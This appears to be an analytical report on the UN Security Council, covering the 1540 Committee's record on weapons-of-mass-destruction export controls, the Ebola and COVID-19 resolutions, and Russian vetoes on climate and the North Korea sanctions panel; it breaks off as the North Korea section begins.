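| Recorded in 2016 | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all possible measures | 51% | 50% | 42% |
| Share of possible measures under paragraph 2 | 61% | 74% | 62% |
| States with a law against non-State actors making the weapon | 146 | 161 | 129 |
| States with enforcement measures for that law | 117 | 142 | 105 |
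| States with export control legislation | 137 | 130 | 103 |
| States with a control list | 94 | 108 | 77 |

The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because customs officers need a control list to know which goods to stop. Twelve years after the Council ordered export controls, 116 states had no such list on record for biological materials. Biological security was the weakest area overall. The background paper warned against reading too much into this, since the biological treaty regime gives states fewer binding rules to build on than the nuclear and chemical regimes.

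The share of measures in place varied more by region than by type of weapon. The western group of states had 85 per cent of the possible measures and Eastern Europe 80 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the Asia-Pacific region, 39 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean and 28 per cent in Africa. Part of the difference arises because some regions have less to control. The experts used the same list for a region with more than 600 nuclear facilities as for one with four. The Committee admitted that taking industry and trade into account might be useful. It also pointed out that smugglers can route goods through any country, so a state with no reactors may still matter as a transit point. Many governments therefore should not aim for a score of 100 per cent, but a country with a port and no export law has a real gap.

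A law counts as a measure even if nobody enforces it, so a country gets full credit for a strict export statute that it never applies. Even the enforcement entries mostly record penalties that exist in law, whether or not anyone has imposed them. According to the UNODA newsletter, officials made a similar point at an export control forum in Manila in March 2026, saying that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge whether a system worked.

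The trend is also hard to interpret. The overall share rose by about seven percentage points between 2011 and 2016, but the Committee acknowledged that some of the newly recorded measures came from laws passed before 2010 that the earlier matrices had missed. Other measures had disappeared from the record. The Committee again found significant progress in its 2022 review, but the percentages from the two reviews are not directly comparable. It last revised the matrix template in 2017, and a report by the 1540 Committee (2018) describes a proposal to record fewer measures for each state.

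### Any member can object

The 1540 Committee works by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can block a decision, unlike in the Council. The experts' proposals go through a no-objection procedure, which means they pass unless a member objects. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) describes a long-running dispute over this rule. The United States wants the Committee to supervise its experts less closely, while Russia insists that they act under the Committee's strict direction.

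The dispute goes back at least to the 2016 review. Britain, the United States and Spain, which chaired the Committee, wanted a strong outcome, while Russia and China saw no need for radical change. Members disagreed over whether the experts could propose visits themselves. Some feared that pointing out gaps would amount to "naming and shaming" or would burden small countries that posed no risk. Spain also proposed merging the Group of Experts and the UN staff who support the Committee into a new directorate. This met wider resistance, because members worried about the cost and the permanent members appeared wary of losing influence. The Council then adopted Resolution 2325 unanimously, but King's College London's *UNSC adopts resolution 2325 (2016) after comprehensive review of UNSCR1540 (2004)* found little new in it.

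The Committee went through six revisions of its draft work programme for 2025 and adopted none of them. It had no chair until the end of May that year because Council members were slow to allocate committee chairs. At a Council meeting that August, summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the American delegate accused Russia of keeping the Committee's experts away from training courses and conferences, particularly those with Western sponsors or on sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens. He said Russia had recently objected to an expert attending a forum on the Biological Weapons Convention. He blamed China for the failure of the work programme, saying it had spread a false account of how export controls affect trade. China's delegate spoke again to reject this.

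Russia answered that the Committee must stay within its mandate, which did not include "control and oversight". That is correct about inspections, which the Council never authorised, but an expert who gives a talk at a regional workshop is not exercising control over a state. Russia had also been a member in 2016, when the Committee agreed by consensus on a report describing full implementation as a task "requiring the oversight of the Committee". The objections seem to be more a way of keeping the experts out of meetings where Western governments set the agenda than an interpretation of the mandate, though Russia would no doubt reply that the Western sponsors had politicised those meetings first.

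The objections continued into 2026. In March the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, called them unwarranted and asked for their immediate reversal. The Committee again had no chair, so the United States, as Council president that month, gave the annual briefing. Six of the nine experts were in post. In 2024 Russia had used its veto to end the work of the experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea. It has had no such opportunity with the 1540 experts, because their Committee's mandate runs until 2032, but under the no-objection rule it can stop them from travelling without using a veto.

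It is hard to say how much monitoring has been lost this way. Committee members and experts took part in 89 outreach events in 2014 and 32 in 2024, but vacancies and tight budgets may explain part of the fall.

The technical reference guide is a clearer example of delay. In Resolution 1977 (2011), the Council asked the Committee to consider preparing one to help governments carry out their duties. The Committee approved its first guide in about September 2025, and it was on the website by mid-November. The guide covers only export controls, and governments do not have to follow it. For fourteen years, states had no official guide to what "appropriate effective" export controls meant, though the Stimson Center credits model laws and shared examples with bringing them closer to a common understanding.

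### Did the resolution produce the laws?

Defenders of Resolution 1540 reply that many of these laws, and much of the assistance, would not exist without it. The average number of measures per state rose from 93 in 2008 to 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016. Kyrgyzstan adopted a national control list in 2014, Ghana and Jamaica passed nuclear regulation acts in 2015, and all three reported these measures to the Committee. Six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional association, now have export control legislation.

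This evidence does not settle whether the resolution caused governments to pass these laws. A government may report to the Committee a law it would have passed anyway to support trade, comply with a nuclear treaty or meet its own safety rules. The ASEAN figure can also suggest that the resolution had limited effect, since five governments still had no such legislation more than two decades after the Council ordered it.

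The Committee has better evidence on the effects of direct contact with states. The 1540 Committee's *Review of the implementation of resolution 1540 (2004) for 2015* (2015) records that Zambia sent its first report after a visit that April, and that Senegal and Togo submitted action plans after theirs. Such documents are useful, but they do not themselves stop shipments. In Africa, where the Committee had stepped up its work with governments and the African Union, the share of recorded measures rose by about ten percentage points between 2011 and 2016, more than the world average. The experts also found that states taking part in more events had more measures in place. But governments choose whether to invite the Committee or send officials to its events, and those that do are probably the ones already planning to act.

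Comparing duties avoids some of this difficulty. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention already have to ban private persons from making chemical weapons, and 161 states had such a law in 2016. No nuclear or terrorism treaty requires a law against private persons acquiring the means of delivering a nuclear weapon, such as a missile, but Resolution 1540 does. Just 41 states had such a law that year, compared with 40 five years earlier. The Committee partly attributed the low figure to the absence of a treaty duty. If the resolution alone were enough to get parliaments to legislate, the number should have been much higher.

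Bans on transporting chemical weapons are a counterexample in the same data. The chemical treaty does not require these bans either, yet the number of states with one rose from 50 in 2011 to 106 in 2016. Some of the increase may come from older laws that the experts had overlooked, or from terrorism statutes broad enough to cover transport. Even so, it suggests that the resolution can lead a government to go beyond the treaty when it is already revising its chemical weapons law and has the resolution's list of duties in front of it.

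The resolution also has benefits that the matrix does not capture. The Stimson Center found that writing a report makes ministries of trade, finance, health and foreign affairs talk to each other about a subject that no single ministry is responsible for. At least one former critic now supports the resolution to some degree. India, whose ambassador asked in 2004 who would monitor the monitors, now runs an annual training programme on the resolution with the UN. More than 20 officials from nine countries attended in February 2026.

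On this evidence, the resolution has probably helped by prompting states to act and by channelling aid to them. It has had the most effect where a treaty, a donor or a government's own plans also supported the same measures. There is little sign that the binding force of paragraphs 2 and 3 had much effect on its own.

### Two other ways of checking

The Counter-Terrorism Committee, which monitors how states implement Resolution 1373, is more active than the 1540 Committee. Since 2005 it has sent teams to more than a hundred countries to examine their laws, border posts and police cooperation. Like the 1540 Committee, it needs the host's consent, but it has a permanent staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, and chooses which governments to approach instead of waiting for them to ask. The teams make recommendations, and their reports normally remain confidential unless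 the government agrees to release them.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, goes further even though its forty recommendations are not binding. Assessors drawn largely from other governments visit a country and grade it on each recommendation, and since 2013 they have also graded how well its system works in practice. The FATF publishes the results. It places countries with serious weaknesses on what bankers call the grey list. It places the worst cases on a second list and warns other governments to protect themselves.

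In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country went on the FATF's grey list. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries were more likely to bring their laws on terrorist financing into line with the FATF's standards, and she attributed this to pressure from banks and investors. Resolution 1373 had required states to criminalise terrorist financing since 2001, but the prospect of more expensive credit seems to have mattered more to many governments.

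Publicity alone does not explain the difference, because the 1540 matrices are also public and anyone can see which boxes are empty. The FATF also has specialists judge compliance on a fixed schedule, and private firms impose the penalty without a Security Council vote, so a permanent member cannot veto it. The effect of the counter-terrorism visits is harder to isolate, because the FATF was pressing many of the same governments over the same laws. Choosing which states to visit is plainly better than waiting for an invitation, but there is less evidence that visits with confidential findings change a reluctant government's mind.

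The FATF's method has drawbacks. Banks sometimes cut off whole countries, including their charities and migrant workers, and a government desperate to leave the list may pass a law it cannot enforce. The FATF began grading practical results partly for that reason. The FATF's leverage also depends on how much a country needs foreign capital, and North Korea and Iran have spent years on its most severe list. Export controls have no obvious equivalent to the banks. The logistics company DHL told the 1540 experts in March 2026 that it checks shipments and customers against UN, American and European sanctions lists. But the 1540 Committee publishes no list of countries with weak controls that such a firm could use. The Committee's members would probably not agree on one, given the objections to naming and shaming in 2016.

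### Preparing for 2027

The Committee has until December 2027 to finish its next comprehensive review. It agreed on the method in December 2025 and has begun to update the matrices. It asked governments to send new information for them by the end of May 2026. In late June the experts briefed a director of the UN disarmament office on the preparations. Britain wants the review to produce clear recommendations and direct help to the states that need it most. Britain also plans to redo its own matrix from scratch.

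The Committee adopted its 2026 work programme after a single draft, with minor changes. Six versions had failed the year before. Laura Navalta, the British adviser who worked on the programme, gave UNODA several reasons, including her team's long familiarity with the other members' positions. She also said the draft had deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. If the Committee drafts its review in the same way, it will probably leave out the experts' freedom to travel and to propose visits.

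## Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020: disease as a threat to peace

Resolution 1540 gave every government binding duties, and many were slow to carry them out. Ten years later, in Resolution 2177, the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace, which it had never done for a disease, but it did not order any state to act. Money, soldiers and health workers reached the region over the following months. In 2020, when the far larger COVID-19 pandemic had spread to all five permanent members, the Council took months to agree on a resolution, which did not declare the pandemic a threat to international peace.

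### From Guinea to New York

The first known patient was a two-year-old boy in Meliandou, a remote village in Guinea, who fell ill in December 2013. Travellers carried the virus overland into Liberia and Sierra Leone. Guinea's health ministry notified the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, in March 2014. In July the members of the Security Council expressed "deep concern" in a press statement.

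On 8 August WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared the outbreak a public health emergency of international concern. That category comes from the International Health Regulations of 2005, which have 196 states parties and set rules for controlling the spread of disease across borders. The declaration allowed her to issue temporary recommendations, which do not bind states. She advised countries with Ebola to screen departing travellers for fever, and advised against general bans on international travel. In *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations*, Burci and Quirin (2014), both lawyers at WHO, call such recommendations authoritative guidance and add that a state going beyond them must justify doing so.

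On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote jointly to the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asking for a coordinated international response and support for economies damaged by travel and trade restrictions. On 2 September Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity running treatment centres in the region, called on governments to send military help, which it had never done before in an epidemic. Liberia's defence minister, Brownie Samukai, then told the Council that his country's existence was "seriously threatened". *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential to Preventing the Threat* (2014), from Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, quoted him and argued that the Council should act.

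The United States held the Council's presidency in September 2014. According to The Global Observatory, the American ambassador, Samantha Power, proposed an emergency meeting on Ebola, using the planned withdrawal of UN peacekeepers from Liberia as the occasion. On 15 September the Council postponed the withdrawal in Resolution 2176, which expressed grave concern about the virus but did not call it a threat to international peace. Three days later it unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which did. The official draft from the UN Security Council (2014) lists a record 134 co-sponsors, including all five permanent members.

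Ban had already decided to create a UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER). He informed the Council and the General Assembly on 17 September, and the Assembly backed the plan in a resolution on 19 September. Burci and Quirin describe UNMEER as an innovation, since it was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission. Resolution 2177 does not mention it. UNMEER, the largest new institution of that week, therefore rested on the Secretary-General's authority and the Assembly's support, and did not need a Council finding.

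### A finding without orders

The full text of Resolution 2177 appears in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). In the preamble, the Council determines that the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" in Africa "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". Of the thirteen operative paragraphs that follow, four begin with "calls on", three with "encourages" and two with "urges". In three others, the Council expresses concern, commends relief workers and makes a request of the Secretary-General. It uses the word "decides" only in the last paragraph, to keep the subject on its agenda.

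The Council called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions that isolated the affected countries, and on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving them. It asked for field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft and trained staff, and urged states to implement WHO's temporary recommendations. Neither the Council's requests nor WHO's recommendations were binding, and a government that kept its borders closed would probably not have breached any obligation under the Charter.

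Lawyers disagreed about which part of the Charter the Council had used, because the resolution cites none. The international law blog post *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola* (Opinio Juris, 2014) placed it under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, "apparently due to concerns from Russia". The evidence for this explanation is thin, since the Russian delegate raised no legal objection in the public debate and his government co-sponsored the text. *Infectious Diseases as a New Threat to International Peace and Security* (Pavone, 2016) read the requests as recommendations of provisional measures under Article 40, but that article is about calling on "the parties concerned", which fits an epidemic awkwardly. Burci and Quirin thought that the finding pointed to Chapter VII, although the Council took no enforcement action under it. Their reading is the most natural, because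 the finding uses the language of Article 39. The choice makes little practical difference, since the paragraphs are exhortations on any of these readings.

In law, the finding of a threat mainly gave the Council the option of ordering measures in a later resolution without first arguing over whether an epidemic fell within its powers. The Council never used that option. In 2004 a panel of senior figures advising the Secretary-General had envisaged the Council working with WHO to enforce quarantines under Chapter VII. Ten years later, the Council used much milder language, asking governments to keep their borders open.

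The Council called Ebola a threat to peace, which it had declined to do for AIDS. In Resolution 1308 of 2000, the Council stressed that HIV/AIDS, if left unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security", and dealt mostly with HIV prevention and training for peacekeepers. In Resolution 1983 of 2011, it recognised the epidemic as a challenge to the progress and stability of societies, and called for HIV prevention and treatment in the work of peacekeeping missions. Neither resolution found a threat to peace. Later writers sometimes overlook this distinction. *Dimensions of Health Security*, for example, presents Resolution 1308 as recognising that health problems are threats to international peace, although the words it quotes describe only a possible risk.

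The AIDS resolutions also make it harder to argue that the finding had much practical effect. The Global Observatory cites the scholar Nana Poku, who argued that Resolution 1308 led to several global initiatives, including the Global Fund to Fight AIDS and the American programme PEPFAR. These became some of the world's largest health programmes. If Poku is right, the Council's attention can help raise money without a finding under Article 39.

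### How a virus could threaten peace

The case for the finding rested largely on the three countries' recent history. Liberia and Sierra Leone had emerged from civil wars about a decade earlier, and all three were on the agenda of the Peacebuilding Commission, a UN body that supports countries after conflict. In the preamble, the Council warned that the outbreak could reverse their progress and, unless contained, lead to civil unrest and worse security. Liberia's foreign minister told the Council that his government had been struggling to find work for young people, some of them former fighters, and that Ebola had diverted its attention from this. By November, according to World Bank figures that UNMEER's head gave the Council, 46 per cent of people working in Liberia when the outbreak began had lost their jobs. The government's revenue was falling and its costs were rising.

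Wilson's *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak* identifies six reasons that governments and officials gave in their speeches for treating the outbreak as a threat to peace. They cited the danger to peacebuilding, the complexity of the crisis, the economic damage, the harm to health and food supplies, the likelihood of spread to other countries and the shared interest of all states in stopping the outbreak.

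Most of these reasons would apply to any severe epidemic. A new strain of influenza also crosses borders and damages economies, often faster than Ebola does. The fragility of post-war states supports a narrower claim, that this epidemic might restart violence in these countries. France and Rwanda both relied on this argument in the debate. The Council's finding is broader, since it refers to the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak and not to the condition of the affected states. That wording left the Council free to treat an outbreak in a stable country as a threat to peace, though the speeches gave it less reason to do so.

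Colombia made the clearest objection during the debate. It accepted that Ebola could erode stability in some countries but denied that the situation was a threat to international peace in general. It wanted the General Assembly to decide which body was competent. Colombia had still co-sponsored the resolution, and few governments would have wanted to be missing from the list of co-sponsors, even if they had legal doubts.

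Diallo (2018), in *The Ebola Pandemic as a Threat to International Peace and Security*, accepted the finding but raised a constitutional problem. Under Article 12 of the Charter, the General Assembly may not make recommendations on a situation while the Council is exercising its functions there, unless the Council asks it to. Because Article 39 does not define a threat to the peace, the Council can extend its own functions by finding new threats, and each finding can narrow the Assembly's functions even if the Council takes no coercive measure. The problem remained theoretical in 2014, since the Assembly adopted its own Ebola resolution the day after the Council's and nobody tried to stop it. It would be more serious if the Council used a similar finding to impose duties in an area that the Assembly was already negotiating.

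Other critics worried about what happens to health care when governments treat disease as a matter of security, with the urgency and military resources that go with it. Scholars call treating a social problem this way securitisation. One concern is that money then goes to infections that might reach rich countries rather than to ordinary clinics and maternity care, which save more lives in poor ones. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* records another concern, that deploying American troops further militarised humanitarian aid. It also suggests that UNMEER could become a precedent for a new system of outbreak control that would sideline the International Health Regulations.

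The resolution partly answers the last point. It recognises WHO's "central role", cites WHO's plan for stopping the outbreak and asks states to follow WHO's advice. Burci and Quirin saw a division of labour in which the UN handled security and coordination and WHO led on the technical side. They were WHO lawyers and had an interest in describing it that way, but the resolution's text supports them.

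The broader complaint about priorities is harder to answer, though in this case the alternative to securitisation was neglect. Ebola had been spreading for about nine months before the Council voted. Jackson Niamah, a health worker from Médecins Sans Frontières, told the Council by video link from Monrovia that his centre was turning away patients, who were dying at its front door. The Council applied the security label late, and it is hard to believe the three countries would have been better off without it.

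### Money, soldiers and health workers

West Africa received little foreign help before August 2014. *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* reports that China sent aid packages worth more than $5.5 million in April and August, and that large amounts of money and staff from other countries did not arrive until after August and September. On the day of the vote, Ban said the response needed to be about 20 times larger and would cost almost $1 billion over the next few months.

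Much more help came that autumn and winter. The United States pledged 3,000 troops and eventually provided 15 treatment units with 1,700 beds, while China provided one unit with 100 beds. The United States also set up 12 laboratories, Canada 16, Britain three and China two. Cuba sent a medical brigade. By the end of the year the US Congress had approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola, which *Between Securitisation and Neglect* describes as more than any emerging infectious disease had received before. The article also credits the UN debate with a galvanising effect.

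The funding totals are uncertain. *News* (2015), a round-up in a global health journal, cites a report that a third of the $2.9 billion pledged by donors had not reached the three countries by the end of 2014. *A systematic examination of international funding flows for Ebola virus and Zika* (Quirk, Gheorghe and Hauck, 2021) compared three financial databases with the published literature and found that totals for money paid out on Ebola between 2014 and 2019 ranged from $2.5 billion to $13.1 billion, depending on the source. According to the literature, American agencies and local authorities received between 23 and 36 per cent of the funding, so part of the American contribution probably never left the United States.

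UNMEER's record was mixed. Its head, Anthony Banbury, told the Council on 21 November that the mission had done in 30 days what normally takes a UN mission several months. By then it was operating in all three countries. Among known cases, responders were isolating patients at 55 per cent of the target rate and carrying out safe burials at 87 per cent, though Banbury warned that many cases were still unknown. According to *The Ebola Outbreak*, later review panels found that UNMEER brought high-level political and financial support but that coordination became more difficult while it was there. In Sierra Leone, British officials at first preferred to work around it, even though Britain had voted for the resolution and welcomed UN coordination.

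The effect of Resolution 2177 on the increase is hard to separate from that of other events. Banbury told the Council that its attention had been "extremely important" in mobilising political will and resources. He was well placed to know, but the mission he was discussing depended on Council members' support. Shortly before the vote, President Barack Obama had announced the American deployment and Britain had promised hundreds of hospital beds in Sierra Leone, so the largest donors were acting on decisions they had already made. The resolution may have had more influence on smaller donors, because Obama and Power were telephoning heads of state to ask for pledges and many governments announced one during the debate.

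Fear of Ebola also grew in the United States soon afterwards. A traveller from Liberia fell ill in Dallas at the end of September, and two nurses who treated him caught the disease. In October a health worker in Spain became the first known person to catch it outside Africa. Congress would have had a strong reason to pay for Ebola measures that winter even if the Council had never met.

The pattern of aid is perhaps the best available evidence on whether the resolution was the main force behind it. The Council asked for help for all three countries in the same words, but the United States concentrated on Liberia, Britain on Sierra Leone and France on Guinea, countries with which they had old ties. *Did aid to the Ebola crisis divert aid* found that Britain provided $189 million, or 60 per cent, of the Ebola aid to Sierra Leone in 2014, while the United States gave substantial amounts there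 only from 2015. Banbury said at the Council's November meeting that Guinea had not received as much attention or as many resources as the other two (UN Security Council, *Peace and security in Africa*, 2014). If the resolution had been the main force, one would expect the aid to have matched need more closely.

The course of the epidemic doesn't show how much the Security Council's action helped either. The journal article *Ebola* cites an American government forecast that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have between 550,000 and 1.4 million cases in 2015 without intervention. By January 2016, the whole outbreak had reached 28,602 cases and 11,301 deaths. The gap reflects everything that changed after the forecast, including changes the Council did not cause. At the November meeting, the UN's Ebola envoy, David Nabarro, mainly credited West African communities, which had abandoned traditional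 burials and limited physical contact. New weekly cases were already falling or stable by then, while the UN's appeal was still more than $600 million short.

The resolution probably sped up some pledges and gave American diplomats a useful opportunity to ask for them. Nobody has shown that it had any further effect, and the data may not be good enough to show one.

### Closed borders

The Council's request on travel is easier to check, because Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, counted the states that went beyond WHO's advice. In March and April 2015 they searched government websites, travel sites and news reports, and wrote to embassies where the answer was unclear. They found usable information on 187 of the 196 parties to the International Health Regulations.

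Fifty-eight of those states, or 31 per cent, had exceeded or disregarded the recommendations. Forty-three barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Another eight demanded a medical certificate, six imposed quarantine, and one refused citizens of the affected countries but admitted foreigners who had worked there. The certificates were of doubtful use because symptoms can take three weeks to appear and a test can miss the disease in the first days of symptoms. Bans were most common in the Americas and Africa. Romania was the only one of the 53 states in WHO's European region with a ban.

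A comparison of the survey with the official list of co-sponsors shows that 36 of these 58 governments had co-sponsored Resolution 2177, which contained the Council's request, and that 29 of those 36 barred entry outright. Among the 127 co-sponsors in the survey, 28 per cent imposed restrictions, compared with 37 per cent of the other 60 parties. That difference is small and may only reflect which kinds of country chose to co-sponsor.

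Four states on the list had voted for the resolution as Council members. Australia, Chad and Rwanda barred entry, and South Korea required quarantine. In the September debate, Australia's ambassador had complained that blanket travel restrictions were making it harder to fly in medical staff and supplies. On 28 October, his government suspended visa applications from citizens of the affected countries, and it later extended the restrictions to other foreigners who had recently been there. It said that this was not a travel ban. On 21 November, the Australian foreign minister presided over the meeting at which the Council issued a presidential statement that again strongly urged states to maintain transport links. Such statements need unanimity, so Australia approved the request while it was restricting entry itself.

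The survey is a limited test of the resolution. Rhymer and Speare did not count restrictions before the vote, so they may have missed governments that lifted theirs in response. They studied rules on travellers, while the Council was also concerned with trade and flights. A state may also lawfully go beyond WHO's recommendations if no less restrictive measure would protect it equally well, though few of these governments seem to have tried to show that. Many airlines had also suspended flights despite WHO's objections, and at one point Liberia had six incoming flights a week, down from 27. Royal Air Maroc and Turkish Airlines kept flying, but they were already doing so before the Council asked.

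Even so, it makes sense that the results for money and for borders differed. Sending help earned a government gratitude abroad and reduced its own risk at the source. Opening the border brought a small risk of importing the disease and a large risk of angering voters. Rhymer and Speare note that the Regulations have no clear penalty for states that disregard WHO's advice, and Resolution 2177 did not add one.

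### Congo in 2018

Four years later, Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in provinces where armed groups were fighting and more than a million people had fled their homes. The threat to peace was far more obvious there than it had been in West Africa. UN peacekeepers were already in the area with Chapter VII authority to use force.

In October 2018, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Council adopted Resolution 2439, which condemned attacks by armed groups. *Public Health Round-up* reports that the resolution also called on these groups to respect international law and sought safe and immediate access for medical staff and supplies. The Council did not repeat its 2014 finding that an outbreak was itself a threat to international peace. It had already dealt with the Congo conflict under Chapter VII for years, so a separate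 finding about the outbreak would have added little.

The Council acted more than eight months before WHO declared this outbreak an international emergency, whereas in 2014 it had waited until six weeks after the declaration. The request had little visible effect on the people it addressed. Attackers burned treatment centres in early 2019 and killed a WHO doctor that April. The outbreak lasted until June 2020 and killed more than 2,200 people. Most governments had found it easy to agree with a request for aid in 2014, but armed groups in eastern Congo had no comparable reason to care about the Council's opinion.

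### COVID-19 and the word "WHO"

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. China held the Council's presidency in March and did not schedule a meeting on the pandemic. Some other members also doubted that a health crisis belonged on the Council's agenda. The United States wanted any text to mention that the virus had originated in China, and China refused. The Council first discussed the pandemic on 9 April, in a closed video meeting.

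By then Secretary-General António Guterres had appealed for a global ceasefire so that governments and aid workers could concentrate on the virus. France and Tunisia drafted a resolution to support the appeal. Few members opposed the idea, although Russia and the United States wanted to exempt military operations against terrorists. The main obstacle was whether to mention WHO. President Donald Trump had accused WHO of deferring to China and had announced in April that he was suspending American funding. China insisted that the resolution recognise WHO's work, and the United States would not accept a text that named it. In early May the drafters tried the phrase "specialised health agencies", which plainly includes WHO without naming it, but the United States rejected that too.

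The Council finally adopted Resolution 2532 unanimously on 1 July, in a text that did not mention WHO. As Villarreal (2021) points out, the Council noted the danger the pandemic posed to peace but did not adopt measures under Chapter VII. The table compares the two resolutions.

| | Ebola, Resolution 2177 | COVID-19, Resolution 2532 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO declares an emergency | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
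| Council adopts the resolution | 41 days later | 153 days later |
| Deaths reported by then | More than 2,500 | More than 500,000 |
| Effect on peace | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | "likely to endanger" international peace and security |
| WHO | "central role" | Not named |
| Main request | Aid and open borders | A general ceasefire |

The phrase "likely to endanger" comes from Chapter VI, where it describes disputes and situations that the Council may investigate and make recommendations about, and it falls short of a determination under Article 39. The Council's use of this weaker phrase for COVID-19 is hard to defend on the facts, because by then the disease had reached nearly every country and killed around two hundred times as many people as Ebola had when the Council acted in 2014.

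The Council's ceasefire language in Resolution 2532 was stronger than anything in Resolution 2177. The Council "demands" an immediate end to hostilities in all situations on its agenda and calls for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. The Council often deals with ceasefires, and a demand aimed at combatants elsewhere placed very little burden on the United States and China. The resolution also exempted operations against Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other groups that the Council had listed as terrorist, which allowed several governments to keep fighting.

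The resolution had little effect. Several armed groups had announced truces after Guterres's appeal in March, but most had lapsed by July. In Colombia, the ELN guerrillas responded to the resolution by proposing a 90-day bilateral ceasefire, but the government refused. War broke out between Armenia and Azerbaijan in September and in the Ethiopian region of Tigray in November. An earlier resolution might have prolonged some of the spring truces, but the delay probably doesn't explain much of the failure, because the combatants' reasons for fighting had nothing to do with the virus.

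General hostility between the permanent members does not fully explain why they agreed on Ebola in 2014 but stalled on COVID-19 in 2020. Russia co-sponsored the Ebola resolution with the United States only six months after annexing Crimea. Neither country had anything to lose from the resolution. The epidemic was in three small states whose presidents had asked for help, and nobody held a permanent member responsible for it. In 2020 two permanent members were arguing about the pandemic itself, including where it came from and whether WHO had helped to conceal it, so even a routine sentence thanking WHO would have meant taking a side.

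No permanent member had to cast a veto. France and Tunisia knew that the United States would block any text that named WHO and that China wanted one that did, so they kept negotiating. The voting record therefore shows a unanimous decision but not the three months of deadlock before it. The compromise dropped the disputed words and left a resolution with little in it about controlling the disease.

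The argument over WHO eased after President Joe Biden reversed the planned American withdrawal on his first day in office, 20 January 2021. Five weeks later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2565, a British text that asked for pauses in fighting to allow vaccination and for more cooperation in supplying vaccines to poorer countries. The Council still did not find that the pandemic was a threat to peace. COVID-19 had by then caused about 2.5 million recorded deaths, more than two hundred times the final toll of Ebola in West Africa.

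## How the permanent members decided other cases: three vetoes and one agreement

In the COVID-19 talks, the threat of a veto shaped the text before anyone voted. In three later cases the sponsors called a vote anyway, and Russia vetoed their drafts on climate change in December 2021, on the panel monitoring North Korea in March 2024, and on weapons of mass destruction in orbit in April 2024. None of the three would have imposed a significant new legal duty on Russia. Yet in September 2013 Russia had voted to make its ally Syria give up its chemical weapons, after agreeing on the terms with the United States.

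### Climate change, December 2021

Ireland and Niger wrote the climate draft, starting from a German text that never reached a vote because China, Russia and the United States resisted it in 2020. A year later the United States, under a new president, had changed sides. Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) counted 12 of the 15 members in favour when negotiations began.

The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2021) consists mostly of requests to the Secretary-General. He was to make climate-related security risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies, and to report within two years on how climate change affected conflicts already on the Council's agenda. The only paragraph beginning with "decides" keeps the subject under review. The UN press summary *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*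 describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII, but the draft never mentions that chapter. The draft calls the effects of climate change "a key risk" to peace, which is weaker than determining that a threat to the peace exists.

The draft had 113 co-sponsors. On 13 December, 12 Council members voted for it, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected to a "generic, automatic connection" between climate and security. He argued that because climate change affects the whole world, the draft would provide a pretext for putting virtually any country on the Council's agenda. Two weeks earlier, his deputy had told reporters that using Chapter VII for climate matters "might be very dangerous". Russia and India also wanted to keep the subject in the UN climate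 convention, where nearly all states take part and decide by consensus. India's ambassador said that moving it to the Council would let a few states decide without most developing countries, even though many Council members had done the most to cause climate change.

Niger asked why the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 when WHO already existed. Russia had voted for those resolutions, so its argument about the proper forum was at least inconsistent. India's complaint is harder to dismiss. Kenya voted for the draft but declined to co-sponsor it, and its ambassador wondered what the draft's strongest supporters hoped to do in New York that they had been unwilling to do at the Glasgow climate conference a month earlier. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reported that France did not co-sponsor the draft because it feared a Russian veto would set back the Council's discussions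 of the subject.

Russia had offered a narrower text on the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, that mentioned climate among other causes of instability. The Council abandoned it by the end of 2021 (Security Council Report, 2022). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expected the veto to delay a general resolution by another year or two. But in January 2026 the Planetary Security Initiative (2026) still found no general climate mandate, though the mandates of 11 UN missions mentioned climate.

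### The North Korea panel, March 2024

The Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes in 2006. In 2009 it added a panel of experts to investigate how the country evaded them. The Council renewed the panel's one-year mandate unanimously for 14 years. The American draft of March 2024 would have extended it to 30 April 2025 without adding any sanctions.

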